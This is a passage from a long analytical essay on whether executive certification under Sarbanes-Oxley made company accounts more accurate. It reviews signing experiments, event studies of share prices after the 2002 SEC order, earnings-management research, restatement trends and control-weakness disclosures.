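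Taylor's case is worrying because certification depends on people passing bad news upwards, and a manager who had read about the case might decide not to write the email. But this danger already exists under section 906, because the prosecutors used the protests to prove knowledge. A recklessness standard would add some risk for executives who hear a warning and misjudge it, though those who investigated it properly could point to what they had done.

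The argument for criminalising recklessness seems fairly strong for company accounts, because auditors and accounting standards give a jury some idea of what a careful executive would check. It is weaker for figures with no agreed way to check them.

### Experiments on signing

The best-known evidence that signing reminds people to be honest has been discredited. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) compared people who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, with people who signed at the bottom. In a laboratory experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and were paid for each one. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, which suggested greater honesty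 because higher mileage can raise the premium.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included all five original authors, then failed to find the effect in five related experiments and in a direct repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the experiment began, which should not have happened if the insurer had assigned them at random. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical figure. The journal retracted the original paper the following month, and in 2023 Data Colada reported evidence of tampering in its laboratory data too.

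The failed replications are evidence against moving the signature to the top of a form. They are much weaker evidence about executive certification, because they mainly compared two places to sign, and no participant risked prison.

Davidson and Stevens (2013), in *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?*, came closer by varying certification itself. They had 124 students play an investment game for real money. In each of nine rounds, an investor received between $5 and $13 and decided how much to give a manager. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the manager decided how much to return. The players were anonymous and changed partners between rounds, so a manager who kept everything faced no punishment.

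One group played without a code of ethics. Before each round, managers in another group saw a short code that called for fairness, honesty and integrity. In the last group, managers also chose whether to certify that they would follow the code, and investors saw the choice before deciding how much to invest.

| | No code | Code only | Code and certification choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that investors handed over | 36.9% | 31.7% | 49.6% |
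| Amount returned, as a share of the amount invested | 63.5% | 59.5% | 89.3% |

The code alone had no effect, but managers who could certify it returned much more. Davidson and Stevens think that certifying made managers feel bound by a promise. Managers refused to certify six times, and returned nothing on five of those occasions and ten cents on the other, so refusing was also a sign that they would keep nearly everything. But the reported percentages imply that managers also certified and then kept everything about 16 times.

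Even with certification, investors got back less than they put in, on average. Managers in the certification group returned 100.3% of the investment in the first four rounds but only 80.5% in the last four, although the decline was no longer significant when Davidson and Stevens left out the first two rounds. Investors, if anything, invested slightly more in the later rounds. This is a reason to be careful with evidence about investor confidence, since people may keep trusting a signature after the signers' behaviour has got worse.

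The experiment shows that a signature can change behaviour without any legal penalty, but the result is less certain than its significance tests suggest, because they treated every decision as a separate observation. The certification group had only 21 managers, each of whom made up to nine decisions. The managers also chose whether to sign, and they were promising to behave well in future, which could change what they did next. Executives have to sign, and most of what they certify has already happened, so an executive signing for last quarter's profit can only correct the report.

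### What accountants, bankers and analysts thought

Engebretson and Meier surveyed five groups about section 302, some time before the 2008 financial crisis. They posted 1,600 questionnaires and received 308 usable replies, a response rate of about 21%. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

| Statement about certification | Bankers | Financial analysts | Public accountants | Accounting educators | Internal auditors |
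|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives investors more comfort after Enron | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.88 | 2.27 | 2.54 |
| It makes companies better at identifying risks and more aware of controls | 2.96 | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| It ensures that reports contain no material untruth or omission | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.51 |
| It is unnecessary because managers already give the auditor similar assurances | 2.61 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.69 | 3.81 |
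| Its costs outweigh its benefits | 2.34 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Executives cannot know that distant operations are free of wrongdoing | 2.31 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| It will make executives want to shield their personal assets | 1.86 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.20 |

All five groups doubted that certification ensures accurate reports. Ensuring accuracy is a very demanding test, though, because even someone who believed that certification had prevented half of all false reports would have disagreed with the statement. No question in the survey covered whether reports had become more accurate. The nearest question was about risks and controls, and every group leaned towards thinking that certification helped with these, although bankers and public accountants were close to neutral.

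Bankers were the most sceptical group on most questions. They depend on company accounts when they lend and earn nothing from compliance work, so their doubts deserve some weight. Public accountants and internal auditors had more to gain, as Engebretson and Meier note that the Act brought accountants new audit fees and gave internal auditors more power to insist on controls. But the educators had no such interest and were among the most favourable.

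A survey like this measures opinions, and bankers and educators see little of what happens inside a company before its officers sign. Engebretson and Meier used internal auditors to represent corporate management. They did not survey chief executives or chief financial officers, who could have said whether they had started asking more questions.

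## How share prices responded when executives first certified in 2002

Share prices are a better guide than a survey to what investors thought of the first certifications, because investors had money at stake. At least six studies have examined share prices around the SEC's order of June 2002, and they disagree. Some found that shares rose when executives certified, by about 1% for banks, while another found no reaction. Investors expected nearly every company to certify, and a lot of other news moved prices that summer, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

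### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed the price of a share. Researchers first work out how the share usually moves with the market, and use this to predict its return (its percentage gain or loss) on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the part they did not predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day a company's executives certify, the predicted return is 1.2%. If the share rises by 2%, the abnormal return is 0.8%. For a company worth $10 billion, that would mean investors valued the news at $80 million.

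A share's price can move for many reasons, so researchers average the abnormal returns of many companies and hope that unrelated news cancels out. This works less well when the event falls on the same day for many companies, because other news that day may have affected all of them.

Prices also react only to surprises. Suppose investors think a company is worth 2% more if its executives certify than if they refuse, and see a 95% chance of certification. The price already includes most of that 2%, so it would rise by only 0.1% if the executives certified but fall by 1.9% if they refused. If investors had seen a 60% chance, certification would have raised the price by 0.8%.

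### Why the order was a useful test

The SEC's order of June 2002 applied only to companies above a certain revenue, so researchers could compare them with slightly smaller ones. The SEC used revenue from the previous year, so a company could not choose whether to be on the list. New laws often don't allow such a comparison because they apply to all companies at once.

Executives also certified on different days. Griffin (2003) sent the SEC an early version of a study with David Lont that tracked the certifications of 691 companies, most of which had to certify by 14 August. About 7% had certified by 2 August and 29% by 9 August, and another 28% certified on the last day. The SEC updated a list on its website daily from 29 July, so investors could quickly find out who had signed.

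The test was far from perfect. Companies could choose when to file before the deadline, so one with healthy accounts might have certified early and had other good news to report. Many companies published their quarterly report on the day they certified. After the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, investors also knew that smaller companies would soon have to certify.

### Studies of all the large companies

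Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns when companies certified, and none around 15 August for those that missed the deadline. They concluded that certification was a "non-event" for both groups.

Haslem explained in an interview with Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". This fits the evidence, since investors already knew that the companies that failed to certify were in trouble. He also said that certification imposed a cost without much benefit, but that doesn't follow from the share prices. Investors may have expected the benefits before the filing day, or the benefits may have come later.

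Griffin and Lont (2005), in *Taking the Oath*, argued that an average return could hide real reactions, because certification might be good news about one company and bad news about another, and the two returns would cancel out. They therefore measured how far each share moved relative to the market, in either direction, and compared this with the same companies' movements in 1995–2001.

In the 2003 version, which covered 645 companies, prices moved unusually far around four dates: 27 June, when the SEC issued the order; 25 July, when Congress passed the Act; 2 August, when the SEC proposed extending certification to all companies; and the 14 August deadline. Shares of companies that certified on 14 August moved by 2.55% on average relative to the market, compared with 1.48% on equivalent filing days in earlier years. Movements were also larger than in earlier years on most other filing days.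 But after allowing for profit announcements and general differences between 2002 and earlier years, Griffin and Lont found a significant reaction to the filings only around 14 August.

These movements are hard to attribute to certification. Griffin and Lont included the day before and after each date, so their window for the order began on 26 June, the day after WorldCom disclosed its false accounts. The Act that Congress passed on 25 July contained many reforms besides certification.

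A different problem is that the S&P 500 index of large companies rose by 4% on 14 August, according to domain-b's *American CEOs swear to reassure investors*. Griffin and Lont subtracted the market's return from each share's return without allowing for how strongly the share usually follows the market. A share that normally moves half as much as the market would have risen by 2% with no news about the company, and they would have counted this as an unusual movement of 2%. When they compared shares with others in the same industry instead, the 14 August effect shrank by almost 30% and was only marginally significant.

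Larger price movements are also not a sign that investors felt reassured. In his letter to the SEC, Griffin suggested that investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. He warned that if the extra volatility lasted, companies might have to pay more to raise money.

Griffin and Lont also repeated the earlier test of whether shares rose or fell, using returns above or below the market's:

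| Day of certification | Companies | Average return relative to the market | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 33 | −0.2% | No |
| 8 August | 35 | +1.9% | Yes |
| 9 August | 56 | 0.0% | No |
| 12 August | 69 | −0.6% | Yes |
| 13 August | 144 | −0.5% | Yes |
| 14 August | 196 | +1.0% | Yes |

Companies that certified on 14 August gained, while those that certified a day earlier lost. Other news on each day seems a more likely explanation for this difference than certification reassuring investors. On 8 August, for example, the International Monetary Fund announced a $30 billion rescue of Brazil that lifted bank shares, and Citigroup and Bank of America were among the companies that certified that day. The average gain across all 533 companies in the table was about 0.2%.

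Bai and colleagues found a significant gain on the day of filing for the 816 companies that used the SEC's exact wording. They found no significant gain for the five whose officers explained why they could not certify, and concluded that investors had rewarded proper certification. But the average for those five was higher than for the 816, and five companies are too few for a reliable test. The size of the effect is also unclear, because Bai and colleagues scaled the returns so that a typical value should be around 1 but report averages above 100. Their test also treats every company as separate evidence, even though hundreds filed within the same few days.

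### Banks

Hirtle found a clearer reaction among bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, and a bank can change its investments quickly, so investors may have had more doubts about banks' accounts than about those of other companies. But the Federal Reserve already reviewed these companies' financial reports, which should have given investors some confidence in them.

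The study covered 40 companies, all of which certified on time. Their share prices did not react significantly when the SEC's chairman raised the idea in May or when the SEC issued the order in June. On the days the companies certified, the average abnormal return was 0.2% to 0.3%, depending on the statistical method, and could easily have been due to chance.

The first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on 31 July, and shares of those that had not yet certified rose by about 0.6% the same day. Hirtle suggests that seeing the first two certify led investors to expect that the other banks would too. Adding each bank's return on 31 July to its return on the day it certified gives an average gain of 0.85% to 1%, which was statistically significant. But the reason for adding the two came from the pattern in the returns, so the total should be treated with some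 caution.

To check whether other banking news had caused the gains, Hirtle looked at the 25 next largest bank companies, which were too small to be covered by the order. Their abnormal returns were not statistically significant, and Hirtle concluded that certification had caused the gains at the covered companies. But on 31 July the smaller companies under the order gained 0.7% to 0.8%, and the companies outside it gained 0.2% to 0.3%. The gap was only about half a percentage point, and Hirtle did not report testing whether it was significant, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

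The differences among the certifying banks suggest that doubt mattered. Banks with more problem loans gained more, as did banks whose debt the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated differently. Each step of difference between the two ratings went with an additional gain of about 0.7 percentage points. These patterns come from only 37 companies.

Hirtle also looked at whether analysts agreed more about banks' future profits after certification, measuring the spread of their forecasts for each quarter as a share of the median forecast. Between the six quarters before the third quarter of 2002 and the five after it, the spread at the certifying companies fell by about one percentage point relative to the 25 companies outside the order.

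Most of this difference came from the comparison group. After allowing for seasonal differences, the spread fell by about 0.2 points at the companies under the order and rose by about 0.8 points at the others. Certification can't easily explain why the two groups diverged, because the SEC's permanent rule took effect on 29 August 2002, so executives at the comparison companies were also certifying throughout the later period.

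### Expected and surprising signatures

The findings of no reaction among all large companies and a small gain at banks may both be right. More than 95% of the companies facing the August deadline certified by then, and most had given investors little reason to expect otherwise. In the earlier example, when the chance of certification was 95%, shares gained only 0.1% on the day itself. In August 2002 the certifying companies' shares typically moved about 2% up or down relative to the market on the day they filed. With that much variation, the average for 645 companies would often be 0.1% higher or lower by chance, so a study of this size could easily miss the effect.

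Share prices should react more to certification where investors had doubts about a company, and *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that they did. Shares of companies that certified by 14 August rose on average, and they rose more if the company was under investigation, had Arthur Andersen as its auditor or recorded revenue aggressively. These differences are better evidence that certification affected prices than the average gain is, because general good news on a filing day would not obviously raise the shares of Andersen's clients more than others.

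Chang and colleagues also found that bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, narrowed after certification. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that other traders know more than they do. But spreads can also narrow when traders become less nervous about the market as a whole, so this result is harder to attribute to certification.

The share price response may also have depended on who signed. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, found larger gains where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards. Such executives may have more money and reputation to lose from a false certification, which would make their signatures more believable. But they may also run different kinds of companies, and investors could have been responding to that.

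All of these studies could have missed a benefit that the whole market shared, because researchers subtract the market's movement. The companies under the order made up so much of the market that if certification raised all their shares equally, most of the gain would disappear from the results. A strategist did tell CNN Money (2002) that the certifications had "calmed things down", and the article suggested that the effect was clearest in the corporate bond market. The S&P 500 rose 4% on the day of the deadline, which is consistent with a shared benefit, but a single day's rise could have had many other causes.

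### Confidence is not accuracy

Even a clear rise in share prices would show only that investors had become more confident in the accounts. If a chief executive certified a false report and investors believed it, the shares could rise just as they would at an honest company. Davidson and Stevens's investment game suggested the same risk.

The statements due in August 2002 mainly covered reports that companies had already published, so signing could make those reports more accurate only by prompting a correction. Interpublic, an advertising group, restated five years of earnings around the time of the deadline, after finding $68.5 million of costs that it had not recorded properly. But if certification made executives ask more questions, most of the improvement would have come in later reports. Share prices in August 2002 could reflect only what investors expected of those later reports, so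 researchers had to examine the accounts to find out whether accuracy improved.

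## Whether company accounts became more accurate after 2002

Company accounts probably became more accurate after 2002, but it is much harder to tell how much certification contributed. Every company that files periodic reports had to start certifying at about the same time, so researchers can't compare them with similar US companies that didn't certify. The Act's other reforms and the collapse of Arthur Andersen also affected accounts in those years.

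### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers can't directly measure the accuracy of a company's accounts because they can't see its true profit. Instead, they look for signs of manipulation, most often discretionary accruals.

An accrual is a part of reported profit that doesn't match the cash a company received or paid in the same period. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit although no cash has arrived. Managers have to estimate how many customers will never pay, how long a machine will last and how much stock will go unsold. An optimistic estimate raises this year's profit but usually lowers a later year's, when the bills go unpaid or the machine breaks down.

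Total accruals are simple to calculate:

total accruals = profit − cash flow from operations

Researchers then estimate what accruals would normally be for a company of that kind. They mostly use versions of a model that Jennifer Jones published in 1991, such as this one:

normal accruals = k1 + k2 × (growth in sales − growth in unpaid customer bills) + k3 × property and equipment

Researchers estimate the three k values from the accounts of other companies in the same industry and year. Discretionary accruals are the part of a company's accruals that the model does not explain.

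Suppose a company with assets of $100 million reports a profit of $8 million and an operating cash flow of $5 million, so its total accruals are $3 million. If the model predicts accruals of $1 million, the company's discretionary accruals are $2 million, or 2% of its assets. The managers may have understated how many customers' bills would go unpaid to reach a profit target. But the company may instead have made a large sale on credit to a reliable new customer in December, and the model would produce the same figure in either case.

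The measure also misses some frauds. In the earlier example of repairs booked as equipment, the false entries raised profit by $39 million and operating cash flow by $40 million, so total accruals changed by only $1 million. WorldCom's treatment of its line costs worked the same way. The measure would also show little change if a new law made every company in an industry equally honest, because researchers estimate normal accruals from the rest of the industry.

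Restatements, disclosed control weaknesses and detected frauds are more concrete measures, but they capture only the problems that someone finds. Suppose companies make 100 serious errors a year, then find and restate 20% of them. If a reform halves the errors to 50 and raises the share found to 60%, restatements rise from 20 to 30 even though the accounts have become more accurate.

### Quarterly accounts after certification

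Quarterly reports are useful for testing whether certification had an effect. Outside auditors review them but do not fully audit them, and management reports on internal control under section 404 only once a year. The officers' signatures therefore accounted for more of the change in quarterly reporting than in annual reporting.

Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, tested whether quarterly discretionary accruals became smaller in absolute value after sections 302 and 906 took effect. They did at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the Act, but reporting quality got worse at companies that had done little of this. Mastrolia suggested that certification might restrain the companies that had manipulated their profits most.

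Regression to the mean could also explain this result. A company's discretionary accruals vary from one period to the next for ordinary reasons, such as a merger or an unusually large order. Suppose two companies' accruals both average 3% of assets over many years, but one company happened to be at 6% before the Act and the other at 1%. A researcher would classify the first as aggressive and the second as restrained. Both would probably be closer to 3% in the next period, so the first would seem to have improved and the second to have got worse, even if the law had not changed. The decline in quality at the restrained companies fits this explanation well, and it is hard to see why certification would have caused it.

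Quarterly accruals are also difficult to model. In *The effects of firm growth*, Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found that the usual models do not properly allow for the accruals that come with a company's growth, so researchers who use them too often find manipulation where there is none. This could matter a lot for a comparison across 2002, because many companies grew at very different rates before and after the technology crash.

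A study of profit forecasts is more favourable to certification. Some companies that exactly meet analysts' forecasts, or barely beat them, probably adjusted their figures to do so. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies exactly met or barely beat forecasts less often in the second, third and fourth quarters after sections 302 and 906 took effect. This finding doesn't depend on a model of accruals, and regression to the mean doesn't obviously explain it. But it compares all companies before and after 2002, when analysts and investors had also become warier of profits that exactly met forecasts.

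### Less manipulation of accruals, more of the business

The best-known study of the whole period, *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007), examined the annual accounts of 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. It measured the size of discretionary accruals, whether they raised or lowered profit, because a company that inflates its profit one year usually has to reverse this later.

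Discretionary accruals grew steadily from 1987, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and then fell. The estimates of Cohen and colleagues imply an average of roughly 12% of assets in 2001 and 8% in 2002. The fall was about three times as large for accruals that raised profit as for those that lowered it, as we would expect if companies had become more reluctant to exaggerate. But the same estimates imply about 9% in both 1999 and 2005. Much of the improvement was therefore a return to the level of the late 1990s.

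Average accruals cover many companies with no particular reason to manipulate their accounts, so Cohen and colleagues also looked at companies that had only just reached a target. The table gives these companies' average discretionary accruals as a share of assets. Positive figures mean that accruals raised reported profit.

| Target the company only just reached | Before the Act | After the Act |
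|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Matching the previous year's profit | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts | 3.2% | 2.4% |

All three differences are statistically significant. But *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) found no significant decline in accrual manipulation at companies close to such targets, so the result may depend on how researchers choose companies and measure accruals.

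Very large accruals are not always a sign of dishonesty. All but one of the companies in the accounting scandals were in the top tenth for discretionary accruals in 2000 and 2001, which suggests that the measure detects some dishonest accounting. But when Cohen and colleagues read the accounts of 12 companies with very high figures, more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges. Companies wrote off many failed investments after the technology bubble burst, which probably caused some of the rise and fall in accruals.

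Managers can also reach a profit target by changing what the company does, without manipulating its accounts. They can cut research, advertising or maintenance, or offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward. A manufacturer can make more goods than it needs, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. Accounting researchers call these methods real earnings management. In a survey of executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal that the study quotes, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

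Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies switched to these methods after the Act, probably because they are harder to detect. Two of their three measures support this. Production costs became unusually high relative to sales, and spending on research, advertising and overheads became unusually low. The third measure, cash flow from operations, rose slightly, although discounts and overproduction would tend to reduce it. Their combined index is hard to interpret because it adds the three measures without reversing the sign for spending, so cutting the research budget lowers a company's score instead of raising it.

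Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) repeated the analysis in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* and supported many of its conclusions. But they found that the two trends depended on some research design choices, and that the link between less of one method and more of the other weakened after the Act. They warned against assuming that managers simply swap one for the other.

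If companies switched from inflating their profits to cutting useful spending, certification could have made their accounts more accurate but their management worse. A chief executive who cancels a useful research project to reach a profit target can honestly certify the profit, because the company did spend less. Shareholders might have preferred an inflated figure for one quarter to the loss of the project.

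### Restatements since 2002

Restatements rose for several years after the Act and then fell a long way. *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements 1997-2006* (Scholz, 2008) counted them for the US Treasury. Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covered 2003 to 2012 for the Center for Audit Quality, which the audit profession supports. The later figures come from the Journal of Accountancy's *Financial restatements drop a good sign for reporting quality* and the *Financial restatements report* by Ideagen, a data company. These sources don't all count restatements the same way, so small differences between them mean little.

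| Year | Restatements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 90 | Scholz, for the Treasury |
| 2000 | 205 | Scholz, for the Treasury |
| 2001 | 484 | Scholz, for the Treasury |
| 2002 | 640 | Scholz, for the Treasury |
| 2006 | 1,577 | Scholz, for the Treasury |
| 2006 | 1,784 | Scholz, for the Center for Audit Quality |
| 2009 | 711 | Scholz, for the Center for Audit Quality |
| 2013 | 858 | Journal of Accountancy |
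| 2022 | 402 | Journal of Accountancy |
| 2025 | 391 | Ideagen |

We would expect this rise and fall if certification led executives to uncover old errors, but certification can't explain all of it. Restatements more than doubled in 2001, before Congress passed the Act, and Scholz attributes part of this increase to the economic downturn. Restatements peaked in 2005 and 2006, three to four years after executives began to certify. By then auditors had started to check large companies' controls under section 404, many companies were correcting how they had accounted for leases after a letter from the SEC, and others were restating because they had backdated stock options.

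Most of the additional restatements were also fairly minor. Share prices fell by an average of 9.5% when companies announced restatements between 1997 and 2000, but by only 1.3% between 2001 and 2006. The number of restatements known to involve fraud did not fall, with about 26 in 1997 and 32 in 2006. Fraud's share of all restatements dropped from 29% to 2% because companies were correcting so many ordinary errors. Scholz notes that the fraud count for the later years may grow as the SEC finishes its investigations.

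The fall after 2006 is better evidence of improvement, because the number of serious restatements fell the most. Since late 2004, companies have had to make a special announcement when investors should no longer rely on their published accounts. They made nearly 1,000 of these announcements in 2005 and 255 in 2012. Restatements also corrected shorter periods, averaging more than two years of accounts in 2005 but less than a year and a half in 2012, and the share that reduced reported income fell from 61% to 36%.

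Part of the fall in restatements came from a decline in the number of companies that report to the SEC, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*. Companies and auditors may also have been finding fewer of the errors. Section 404 work had uncovered many of them, and in 2007 regulators issued a new standard for auditors and new guidance for managers on how to do that work.

Serious restatements have continued since the Act. *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), by staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator that the Act created, put them at an average of about 3% of companies a year from 2005 to 2024. In 29% of these cases the company had changed its auditor within the previous year, compared with 11% of companies in general. One likely reason is that new auditors find errors that the old ones missed or accepted, although companies in trouble may also be more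 likely to change auditors. If new auditors are finding the errors, then officers have certified some inaccurate accounts that were corrected only after a new auditor examined them.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, which covers 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022, found that the most serious kind fell from 28% of the total to 18% over the first seven years, then rose to 38% in 2022. Over the decade, 3% of restatements involved fraud, or about 17 a year.

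### Control weaknesses as a warning

Section 302 also gave investors information about serious control problems, which companies previously had to disclose only when they changed auditors. Executives who certify can't honestly call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness.

Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, before section 404 took effect. These were about 4% of the companies in their database. The 261 were smaller, less profitable and more complicated than others, and many blamed the weaknesses on a shortage of qualified accounting staff. One of the 261 was Interpublic, the advertising group that had restated its accounts in August 2002, which disclosed a weakness in how it processed and monitored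 transactions between its subsidiaries.

These disclosures are some of the best evidence that certification itself had an effect, because companies made them under section 302 before any auditor had to report publicly on controls. Most of the problems disclosed were the kind that lead to honest mistakes, and executives can find such problems by asking questions. But companies were already preparing for section 404 in those years, and some may have found their weaknesses that way.

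The disclosures seem to have given investors useful information. Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation*, found that companies reporting control problems had less reliable accruals, and larger discretionary accruals, than other companies.

Most companies with serious control weaknesses did not report them in time. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts because of weaknesses that had existed all along. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while the accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over time. Companies were less likely to report one if they were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for other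 services.

These reports were made under section 404, so they involved more checking than a section 302 certification alone. At larger companies, the outside auditor had examined the same controls and usually missed or accepted the same weakness. Executives are unlikely to have done better without an auditor.

Rice and Weber studied only companies that restated their accounts, so the 32.4% does not measure the success rate of the whole system. They could not have included a company that found a weakness and fixed it before it caused a serious error, because that company would have had nothing to restate. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

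A follow-up study suggests why so few companies gave a warning. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes how Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, compared 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted to one afterwards. The companies that had given a warning were generally punished more:

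- The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them.
- Investors were 5% to 10% more likely to bring a class action.
- They were 15% to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year.

The researchers allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and the fall in the share price. They think a warning makes it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem. Some of the difference may still arise because companies with worse problems are more likely to disclose them, since no statistical adjustment can capture everything a board or the SEC knows. But if the researchers are right, an executive who suspects a weakness has a selfish reason to certify that the company's internal controls are effective, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted.

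The audit profession takes a more favorable view. The director of the Center for Audit Quality wrote in a foreword to Scholz that managers and auditors had assessed controls appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases. That can be true even if most companies with weak controls don't report them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 companies have sound controls and report this correctly, and 15 of the other 50 report a weakness. Then 96.5% of the reports are right, but investors get no warning about 35 of the 50 companies with weak controls. The Center for Audit Quality later found that managers' disclosures of material weaknesses between 2013 and 2022 did not predict restatements.

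### What else changed in 2002

Cohen and colleagues wrote that they could not attribute the fall in accruals to the Act alone, because investors, auditors and regulators had all become more vigilant and managers had seen the publicity over the scandals. They also could not separate the effect of certification from that of the rest of the Act. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's 2014 review of more than 120 papers on the Act, *SOX after Ten Years*, concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved but that research on the cause was weak.

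Executive pay is one of the less obvious alternative explanations. Stock options made up as much as 45% of executives' pay in 2001, and companies whose executives held more unvested options had larger discretionary accruals. After Cohen and colleagues controlled for pay, accruals in 2000 and 2001 were no longer unusually high. The decline after 2002 remained, so pay doesn't explain all of it, but executives who were less tempted to inflate the share price would have manipulated accounts less whatever the law required.

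The collapse of Arthur Andersen is a more serious obstacle to isolating the effect of certification. The firm gave up auditing listed companies at the end of August 2002, within days of section 302 taking effect. Its former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. A correction at one of these companies in 2003 might have come from the new auditor's checks, from an executive nervous about signing, or from both.

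Andersen's collapse also gave researchers a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If so, any higher rate of fraud detection at those companies after the collapse must be the result of closer scrutiny. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 3% of the former Andersen clients and at 1% of other companies. The true rate of fraud would be the same in both groups and at least 3%, so normal scrutiny would be catching at most a third of it.

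"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?", by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected under normal scrutiny. The estimate is based on frauds found at Arthur Andersen's former clients, which were examined more closely after the audit firm collapsed. The paper also estimates that around 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. Both estimates assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, normal scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds. The frauds also began before certification, so the estimates don't show whether signing reduced fraud. But if most frauds go undetected, a modest change in the number detected could easily come from a change in detection rather than a change in the amount of fraud.

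### Looking for certification on its own

The ideal test would compare companies whose executives certify with similar companies whose executives do not. The closest US comparison group is smaller companies that certify but are exempt from the auditor's examination of their controls. The SEC repeatedly delayed section 404 for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's examination.

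In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the threshold for complying with section 404. Executives in both groups certify, so any difference between the groups comes from section 404. Iliev found that complying led companies to report profits more cautiously. Some of the improvement that before-and-after studies find from 2004 onwards is therefore probably due to section 404 rather than certification.

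*Restatements* (2025) reports that the SEC's category for the smallest companies, which are exempt from the auditor's examination, continues to have more restatements than any other. This is weak evidence for or against certification, because small companies also have fewer accountants and there are a great many of them.

Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, used the same threshold to study what happened to chief executives after a restatement. Their theory was that being subject to section 404 makes a company look respectable, so it is under less pressure to dismiss anyone when its accounts turn out to be wrong. "Certification" in the title refers to this effect of the law, not to the officers' signatures, which the study did not test.

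| Chief executives replaced within a year of a restatement | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies exempt from section 404 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 17 |
| Companies just above the threshold | 6 of 27 | 8 of 34 |

They reported that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive after the Act and that the others became 26% less likely to. The table shows the increase at exempt companies, though they had only one dismissal before the Act. At the others, the rate in the table rose from 22% to 24%, and the decrease appears only after statistical adjustments to a sample of 84 companies. They also found no change for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. If boards had been punishing people for signing false certifications, finance chiefs should have lost their jobs more often too.

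Banks are another partial comparison, because a 1991 law already required managers of US banks to attest to their controls every year and outside accountants to report on those attestations. Ge and McVay found that banks and insurers made up 22% of companies in their database but only 9% of those that disclosed material weaknesses under section 302. A decade of attestation may have led banks to fix their controls earlier. But regular government inspections, or the outside reports that the 1991 law required from the start, may also explain the difference.

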